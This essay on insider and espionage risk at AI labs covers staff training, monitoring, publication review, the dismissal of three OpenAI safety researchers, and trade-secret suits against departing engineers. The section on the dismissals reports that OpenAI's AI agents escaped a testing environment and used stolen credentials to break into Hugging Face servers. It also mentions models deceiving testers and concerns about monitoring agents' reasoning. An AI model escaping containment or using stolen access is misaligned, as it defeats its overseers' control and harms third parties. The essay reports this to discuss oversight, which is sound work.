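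Rules about personal contacts might have helped less. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and was well known in circles that connect Silicon Valley and Saudi Arabia. OpenAI was holding its own talks with Saudi officials, so it could easily have seen a report of his contact with the minister as good news. The report would have been useful only if someone had compared it with his questions about executives' calendars.

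### What staff hear in training

OpenAI was training its staff to expect spies before it found the recorder. In one scenario, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and, over several visits, asks about work. The company also warns that outsiders may offer money, listen in cafes or try to seduce people. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings, but Mint gives much more detail about OpenAI's.

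The practical advice is for staff to avoid wearing the company's logo outside the office, use privacy screens on their laptops on public transport, and wipe whiteboards after meetings in case someone has compromised the kitchen or cleaning staff. Regular reminders go out in Slack.

Most of this takes almost no money or effort, and the advice about screens and whiteboards guards against methods that hired hackers have shown to work. The social scenarios could have worse side effects. Most strangers at playgrounds are parents, and a researcher who took the warning too literally would become lonely. The training would be better if it described a pattern of questions rather than a type of person, because "be careful with friendly foreigners" would insult many of the lab's own staff.

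There seems to be little public evidence on whether such training changes what people reveal. A lab could test this itself by telling staff that tests happen occasionally, then hiring people to strike up conversations with them at conferences and ask for a harmless planted fact.

Suppose 40 per cent of untrained staff give the fact away, compared with 30 per cent of trained staff. If a spy tries five people, training reduces the chance that at least one talks only from 92 per cent to 83 per cent. Reporting could matter more. If one trained employee in five reports such a conversation, the lab has about a 67 per cent chance of hearing about a spy who tries five people. These rates are invented, but they suggest that training should spend at least as much time on whom to tell about an approach as on what to keep secret.

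People will report a conversation only if doing so is easy and safe. An engineer who realises on the way home that they said too much about chips should be able to send a two-line message and be thanked the next morning. If the first person to report loses access to a project, others may keep quiet.

### Monitoring, relationships, travel and rotation

RAND's higher security levels go well beyond training, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of the measures may need government help. The case for them rests mainly on expert judgement and includes no measured drop in leaks.

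Behavioural monitoring uses software to track files and logins, but it also relies on managers and colleagues to report changes in conduct to a small team, which puts the reports together. This helps because the relevant facts are usually scattered. One person may know about an employee's debt, while another knows about the same employee's odd request for access. But colleagues who report on each other stop confiding in each other, and a vague instruction to report anything suspicious will bring in more reports about people with accents. A lab can reduce both problems by asking for reports of acts, such as entering a room without permission or requesting another team's files, and excluding moods, opinions and origins.

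Relationship reporting means telling the lab about certain contacts, such as a foreign official who keeps in touch or a new partner who works for a competitor. Under RAND's scheme, labs begin monitoring relationships at ISL4. The best argument for reporting is that it weakens blackmail, because a researcher who has already told a security officer about an affair with a competitor's employee is much harder to threaten with exposure.

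The same argument limits what the lab may do with the report. If the lab punishes the affair, it strengthens the blackmailer's threat, because the researcher would then lose their job as well as their marriage if exposed. The rule works only if access to the report is limited to a few named people, the lab uses it solely for security, and an honest report doesn't by itself end a career. Even then, the lab is asking employees about their love lives, which is hard to justify for someone who builds public tests but easier for someone who can move the weights file.

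Travel rules usually require notice of a trip, a clean laptop for the journey and a short conversation afterwards. The clean laptop is the most useful of these measures, because the experts RAND consulted regarded conferences, homes and hotels as less secure than a guarded office, and a thief gains little from a machine with nothing on it. Notice of trips is less useful. Alfozan's lawyers say he travelled to Saudi Arabia and back 20 times in five years, and a log of those trips would not have shown whether he was visiting family or meeting officials. The burden also falls almost entirely on people with family abroad.

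Rotating duties works well for system administrators, because a substitute may notice an account that shouldn't exist. It works less well for researchers, because they take what they know with them. Suppose a lab replaces all 20 members of a compartment each year with people from other projects. After three years, 60 people know the compartment's methods. At the earlier leak rate of 0.1 per cent per person, the yearly chance of a leak from that compartment has risen from 2 per cent to about 5.8 per cent. A lab should therefore rotate the people who hold keys and permissions, and mostly leave researchers where they are.

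In publication review, someone checks papers, talks and blog posts for secrets before they leave the lab. This addresses a danger that RAND's experts stressed, that a speaker will reveal slightly too much in a conference presentation. If a lab produces 150 papers a year and two reviewers each spend three hours on every paper, the work takes 900 hours, or about half of one person's working year. Delay is a bigger problem for a visiting academic who needs the paper to get a job.

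Reviewers can also remove material that is merely embarrassing. A reviewer who reads that a new model deceived its testers might call the finding sensitive, and the author could find this hard to dispute. The lab can guard against this by requiring reviewers to identify the passage and the secret it would reveal, letting the author appeal to someone outside the management chain, and treating silence after ten working days as approval.

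### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Rules that stop staff from passing secrets to a spy can also stop them from warning an outside safety evaluator. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company and the researchers disagree about whether it was trying to stop staff from passing on secrets or from warning an outside evaluator.

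The background was an incident that OpenAI revealed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation.

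*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reprints a post in which Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a guard took his badge and walked him out. He says the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR. Nobody told him what he had said wrong or when, and he received nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was that he had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

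Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to preserve that ability. He says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies leaking any, and the three researchers wrote in their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Wang wrote that the dismissals signalled to everyone still at OpenAI that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

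OpenAI gives a different account. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces a note from the company's research leaders, who write that a thorough investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also refer to a significant breach of trust beyond what the three described in their letter. They say that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, is extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes, and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. They do not say what the breach was, because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

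Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence and good reason to withhold it, and the researchers may not know, or may not have published, everything the investigation found. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule on handling information while doing work the company had assigned them. But OpenAI's claim that its policies were clear is hard to reconcile with Korbak's statement that he still doesn't know which conversation broke them.

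The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. A researcher who has to email METR next week knows that three colleagues lost their jobs, at least one apparently over such communication, but doesn't know what they did, so the safest response is to say less. The blogger thezvi also argues, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, that the episode will chill speech no matter what happened. A short public description of the forbidden conduct, without the secret itself, would have let honest staff know what to avoid.

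OpenAI had dismissed researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. In 2023 Aschenbrenner had written an internal memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", warning that China could infiltrate the company. He shared it with some board members after a hacker took details of the GPT-4 model from OpenAI's Slack, according to the Reuters story in NDTV. His case shows that the people punished under a security rule may include those who complain that security is too weak, though the order of events doesn't show that he was fired because of the memo.

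Letting staff raise security concerns is not enough either. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI employees had been raising such concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show that its security programme is working.

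### Separate channels and rules for outside contact

An employee who thinks a project is dangerous needs to be able to report it to someone other than the project's managers. In a lab with compartments, RAND's protected channels for whistleblowers are of little use unless the person receiving the report has permission to see the material, because otherwise the employee breaks the rules by explaining the problem. That person should not work under the head of research or the head of security, since the complaint may be about either.

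Employees who use the channel have to get an answer. A lab could promise to reply in writing within 20 working days, explaining what it checked and what it will change. The rules should also state who employees can go to next if they find the reply inadequate, such as a board committee or a public authority, and what they may take there. Protection against retaliation matters more than anonymity, because in a compartment of 20 people there may be only two or three who could have written a detailed report.

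Contact with outside evaluators needs its own rules, because it is part of some people's work. For example, before a researcher helps an evaluator investigate an incident, a one-page agreement could name the evaluator's staff and list what the researcher may discuss freely, such as logs of the incident, and what needs approval, such as training methods. It could also name the person who approves requests and give them two days to reply. If a disclosure is later questioned, the researcher can use the agreement to show that it was allowed, or the lab can use it to show which term was broken.

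A named list also protects the lab from impostors, because an employee can check a name against it in a minute. Safety researchers tend to be open with people who share their concerns, so a spy might well pose as an evaluator or a worried researcher from another company.

Stronger protection for people who raise concerns could shield a dishonest employee, who might file a complaint the day before an investigation begins. To address this, the lab can suspend someone's access within minutes on reasonable suspicion, but keep paying them and have an independent reviewer examine the evidence before any dismissal. The reviewer should check in particular whether others who broke the same rule but had never criticised the lab were treated the same way. The employee should get the reasons in writing, with secrets removed if necessary, and a chance to answer them. In a case like Korbak's, a few weeks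 of extra salary would cost a frontier lab very little.

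## When a researcher leaves

When OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, a guard took his badge. A lab can close a departing researcher's accounts just as quickly, but it can't take back what they have learned. While someone works at a lab, their manager can check their logins or move them to another project. Once they leave, the lab loses most of that control, and they may go to work for a company that would benefit from what they know. That helps explain why RAND's experts thought even an amateur could exploit former employees.

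The number of former employees also grows. Suppose a compartment has 20 members, and three leave and three join each year. After five years, 15 former members work elsewhere. If each left with knowledge that stays valuable for two years, about six of them know something valuable at any time, but the compartment's access list shows only the 20 current members.

Researchers who leave may not know which parts of their knowledge are secret. After three years working on training data, a researcher has read hundreds of public papers and internal documents, and often can't remember where an idea came from. They might explain their old lab's best method in their second week at a new job, believing that everyone already uses it.

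### Files, remembered secrets and skill

A departing researcher can take files, specific secrets they remember, and general skill, and American trade-secret law treats each differently. The federal statute, which xAI's *Complaint* (2025) quotes, covers almost any technical or business information if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. Theft and breaking a duty of secrecy both count as "improper" ways to get or pass on such information.

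| What the leaver takes | Example | Legal position | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | The code that filters training data | Taking them without permission can be unlawful even if nobody uses them | Logs, devices, cloud accounts |
| A remembered secret | The exact setting that makes the filter work | Using or disclosing it can be unlawful, as if the leaver had copied it | Often none |
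| General skill | Knowing how to test whether a filter works | The leaver may use it anywhere | Not needed |

A trade secret is usually still protected when a departing researcher carries it only in memory. In 2008, the Ohio Supreme Court held that a client list an employee had memorised could be a trade secret just like a written one. However, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on AI policy, notes that trade-secret law does not cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. It adds that confidentiality agreements can't stop expertise and broadly useful ideas from spreading as researchers change jobs.

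A remembered secret is hard to distinguish from general skill, especially when the secret is that something failed. Suppose a rival plans ten experiments at $2 million each, and a new recruit knows that eight of them failed at their old lab. The recruit can save the rival $16 million by saying "I wouldn't bother with those". The failed results may legally be trade secrets, but the remark sounds like ordinary good judgement, and the old lab will probably never hear about it.

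### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li was one of the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and helped develop its Grok models. According to the complaint, he had access to components across all of xAI's technology. In July 2025 he received about $7 million from selling his shares. On 25 July, the day the last payment arrived, he allegedly copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. xAI says he renamed and compressed the files and deleted logs to hide this. He resigned on 28 July, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

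On his last day, 1 August, Li signed a certificate stating that he had searched for xAI's documents and returned them. xAI says it trusted the certificate and let him leave without further investigation. It found the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of security logs. According to the complaint, Li then admitted in a handwritten statement that he had taken files, but he had changed the password to the most important account and later said he couldn't remember it.

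Li has denied wrongdoing, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that at a hearing on 2 September 2025, his lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a restraining order but warned that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case.

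Judge Rita Lin set out the terms that day in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Li had three business days to hand over his devices and accounts for examination. He could not work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its confidential information. The order would expire on 7 October unless the court extended it, and it did not decide whether Li was liable.

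The order gave xAI a lot of power, since xAI's own confirmation would end the ban on working for a competitor. Li still had to keep xAI's secrets after the ban ended, but a court's ability to ensure this is limited, because an examiner who can check whether a laptop is clean cannot check what its owner remembers.

### xAI's case against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching engineers to obtain secrets. *XAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* (Tishler, 2025) lists what xAI said it had lost, from Grok's source code to the cabling and cooling of its data centres. OpenAI denied wanting anyone's trade secrets and said that Li had never worked there.

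Lin dismissed the first version in February 2026. Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* quotes her finding that Li and another engineer had moved source code to personal devices, but that nothing indicated OpenAI had told or encouraged them to do so. xAI's lawyers objected that they could not get evidence of encouragement until discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents. When xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate, Lin replied that it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

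The revised complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and wanted to know how xAI had built Grok 4. On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the case permanently. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* reports her finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take or reveal secrets, or that he disclosed any in the presentation. She considered questions about past work a routine part of hiring. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* quotes her concern that a different rule could make employers liable whenever they asked such questions.

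Lin ruled on xAI's allegations before any trial, so the decision does not establish that nothing leaked. It does show that a lab can have a strong claim against a former engineer and none against the company that recruited them. HT Tech's *Apple's Chip Trade-Secrets Suit Against Startup Can Move Forward, Judge Rules* reports a similar ruling from 2023. The judge let Apple pursue three former engineers who had joined the chip start-up Rivos but dismissed its trade-secret claims against Rivos, with permission to revise them.

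Interviewing a rival's employee can expose a company to legal action. In April 2026 a federal judge in California barred the defendants in a dispute between two AI data companies from using information they had allegedly obtained by interviewing and hiring a rival's employee, according to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026).

### Apple's case against OpenAI

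Apple sued OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware chief Tang Tan and an engineer, Chang Liu, on 10 July 2026. Tan and Liu both used to work at Apple. The alleged secrets concern consumer devices, not AI models, but the allegations include most of what can go wrong when people leave. TuttoTech's *Apple-OpenAI, il giudice ordina di consegnare chat e prove sui segreti commerciali* (2026) reports Apple's claims that Liu kept a work laptop and used it to download protected material, and that Tan pressed job candidates to share confidential details. Apple also says that former colleagues told candidates what to take with them and how to avoid its security checks, according to Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026).

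OpenAI denies the allegations and says Apple is portraying ordinary job interviews as theft. According to Freedom Bunker's *Judge “Highly Likely” To Grant Apple Injunction As OpenAI Fires Back* (2026), OpenAI also says that current Apple employees had asked Liu to help them find material for their own work, that Apple's poor account management left former staff with access, and that Tan told his team not to use other companies' secrets.

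OpenAI has also accused an unnamed employee of taking its secrets to Apple. This person came from Apple, stayed six months and went back, allegedly after sending more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts, some just after midnight on the last day. OpenAI says the employee then presented its product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple says it found no evidence of this.

On 13 October Judge Edward Davila gave Apple early access to OpenAI's interview guides, technical presentations about the interviews, and messages between Liu and a colleague, partly because there was a real danger that someone would destroy evidence. xAI never obtained early evidence of this kind. Davila refused Apple early access to OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries.

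At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues and to preserve copies of 14 employees' devices, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. Davila can enforce the agreement, but he has not decided whether OpenAI stole anything.

### From notice to the last day

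When a researcher gives notice, the lab should review what they have recently copied, because a dishonest one will probably copy files before resigning. xAI's software had recorded Li's alleged copying, but nobody noticed until two weeks after he resigned. If someone had checked the previous 90 days of his activity when he gave notice, xAI would have had four days to confront him before he left. The reviewer should look for large transfers, use of personal accounts and deleted logs, and then ask for an explanation, because a large transfer may be innocent, such as a folder of family photographs.

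The lab should reduce a researcher's access on the day they give notice. The manager and the researcher can list the access needed for the handover, and an administrator can remove the rest. The rule should apply to everyone, so that losing access is not an accusation. If a lab escorts everyone out as soon as they give notice, people may stop giving much notice, and some may copy what they want before they give it.

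Apple and OpenAI are arguing in federal court about the return of devices. The remedy is similar whether Liu wrongly kept a laptop or Apple carelessly left accounts open. Someone should check each device against a list of serial numbers, and an administrator should close all the leaver's accounts centrally so that a missing laptop no longer gives access to anything. The lab should also close accounts on outside services, including chat channels, code repositories and AI assistants, and change any shared passwords the leaver knows.

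A signed certificate is worth having, but only after these checks. xAI's exit terms let it inspect a departing employee's personal systems, but xAI says it looked no further because Li had signed. Google got a similar statement from Linwei Ding.

### Naming what stays confidential

The exit interview is the lab's best chance to protect secrets that a researcher will remember. Someone who knows the work should run it, because a personnel officer can't tell a researcher which parts of a training method are public. Specific instructions are more useful than a request to keep "all confidential information" secret, which leaves the researcher guessing. For example, the interviewer could say that the researcher may discuss data filtering and every published method, but not one particular setting or the list of filters that failed.

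A written list of these topics would help a thief find the lab's secrets, so the lab could keep the only copy and let the former researcher come back to read it or ask about anything unclear. Each item should have a review date. A researcher is more likely to respect five specific restrictions, some of which end after 18 months, than a permanent ban on discussing three years of work.

The interviewer should also explain what the leaver may report. US law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had threatened in its exit papers to take away leavers' vested shares if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice. Honest people have reason to distrust a secrecy agreement that also silences criticism.

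Contact should continue after the last day. A former researcher preparing a talk should be able to send a question to a named person and get an answer within a week. Current staff also need a rule, because a former colleague may ask them for a missing detail or they may ask the former colleague for help. If OpenAI's account of Liu is right, Apple employees kept consulting him about internal material after he left.

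### Visitors who return to a home institution

A visitor's departure date is known from the start, so the lab can reduce access gradually. During a six-month stay, the visitor could spend the last month writing up results, without access to new experiments.

A visiting researcher's home institution can complicate their departure. It may own the visitor's laptop and what they write, and it may expect a report. A doctoral student also needs a publishable chapter. If the lab doesn't raise confidentiality until the last day, the visitor may have to break a promise to either the lab or the home institution.

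Before the visit, the lab should agree with the home institution on what the visitor may share afterwards. The agreement could allow one report, which the visitor drafts and the lab checks within ten working days, and set out which results the visitor may publish. The lab should provide a laptop, because it has no right to search a machine that belongs to another university. If the visitor has seen controlled technology, explaining it after returning home may be an export that needs its own licence.

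None of this will help much if a government can order the visitor to tell it more. A court in California has little power over a researcher in another country, and the home institution may be under the same pressure. The lab shouldn't show the visitor any method that it can't accept them reporting.

### Non-competes and paid leave

Confidentiality agreements let former staff work anywhere but forbid them to reveal secrets. A non-compete clause forbids them to work for a competitor for a set period. Compliance with a non-compete is easier to check, because a lab can see where someone works but not what they say there.

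California has refused to enforce most non-competes since 1872, and a law that took effect in 2024 extends the ban to agreements signed in other states. Under federal trade-secret law, judges cannot stop someone from taking a job just because of what the person knows. They need evidence of actual or threatened misuse. Lin's order against Li was lawful because it rested on evidence about files. Keeping a researcher out of OpenAI would be much harder if the researcher had taken no files and only remembered the work.

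Where non-competes are legal, employers may pay departing staff to wait before joining a competitor. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some staff in Britain to paid non-competes of up to a year. A Californian lab could offer a similar paid waiting period as a voluntary deal, though a researcher with a better offer could refuse.

The value of paid leave before a researcher joins a rival depends on how long the secret lasts. If a method will stay ahead of rivals for nine months, six months of leave removes two-thirds of the advantage a new employer could gain. If the lead will last three years, the same leave removes only a sixth. For a researcher who earns $1 million a year, the leave costs $500,000. If 30 such researchers left each year, paying all of them to wait would cost $15 million, so a lab would need to limit the offer to the few who know the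 most.

### What mobility is worth

Restrictions on leavers also slow useful research. In *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023), Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei studied changes in American states' non-compete laws between 1991 and 2014. They found that an average-sized move towards stricter enforcement reduced patenting by 16 to 19 per cent over the following ten years. People changed jobs less often and started fewer companies in innovative industries, which probably slowed the spread of ideas.

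Defenders of non-competes reply that a company will spend less on research if its staff can take the results to a rival. Some evidence supports this too. The economist Jessica Jeffers found that established companies in knowledge-intensive industries invested more when states enforced non-competes more strictly, but that fewer new companies started.

The patent evidence is fairly strong for the economy as a whole but weaker for frontier AI, where companies keep many of their best methods secret instead of patenting them. The history of AI supports the same conclusion. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and a two-year non-compete would have delayed them.

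When a researcher takes a better training method to a second company, the first loses its lead, but the public benefits from having two good models. The public doesn't benefit in this way from the spread of a method that would mainly help people build weapons. Long restrictions are therefore easier to justify for a few dangerous subjects than for everything that gives a company an advantage.

### Publication review and the MAGIC proposal

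A lab can also require former staff to submit papers and talks for review. American intelligence officers accept this requirement for life. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, even though the government conceded that the book contained no classified information. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests review before publication for high-risk AI researchers and organisations, and cites American controls on nuclear weapons designs and sensitive patents as precedents. Such reviews can catch an accidental disclosure in a paper, but they don't cover private conversations.

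*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international lab whose scientists would sign strict confidentiality agreements, with prison among the penalties for breaking them. Non-compete clauses would also keep them out of similar AI projects after they leave. The proposal sets no duration for either restriction. If the non-compete were for life, a scientist who left at 30 could never return to advanced AI, but could still do narrower work such as medical imaging.

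The non-compete would add little inside MAGIC's member countries, where all other advanced AI development would already be illegal. It would matter most in countries that had not joined, where MAGIC would be least able to enforce it. It might also deter good researchers from joining MAGIC. A lifelong duty to keep specific dangerous methods secret seems much easier to defend than banning someone from a profession for life.

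### Rival companies and foreign states

Most of these tools work better against a rival company than against a foreign state. A company has money to lose, needs customers and must obey local courts. OpenAI's promise to leave Apple's alleged secrets alone is valuable because a judge can punish OpenAI for breaking it. A foreign intelligence service doesn't face that threat. It also doesn't need to hire the researcher, so a non-compete or six months of paid leave won't stop it from contacting them as soon as they leave.

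| Tool | Against a rival company | Against a foreign state |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Useful, especially with evidence of copying | Weak once the person is abroad |
| Non-compete | Delays the loss, but mostly void in California | Very little effect |
| Paid leave | Good for secrets that expire soon | May reduce the temptation of money |
| Publication review | Catches mistakes in papers and talks | The same, but misses private reports |
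| Criminal penalties | Deter employees and managers | Deter people who want to stay or return |

To defend against a state, the lab depends more on limiting what people learn before they leave and on help from its own government. Some proposals for international AI agreements would have governments keep track of former researchers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or advanced chips, and suggests checking that they are not working on secret national projects. A government could track that many people, but it would mean watching people who may have done nothing wrong.

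*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also proposes monitoring where former researchers work, and cites a more generous precedent, the International Science and Technology Center. Established in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed, the center helped keep Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects so that they had less reason to sell their knowledge elsewhere. A ban without pay could give researchers more reason to sell theirs. A lab could do the same as the center on a small scale by offering a year of paid safety research to someone who leaves a sensitive project without another job.
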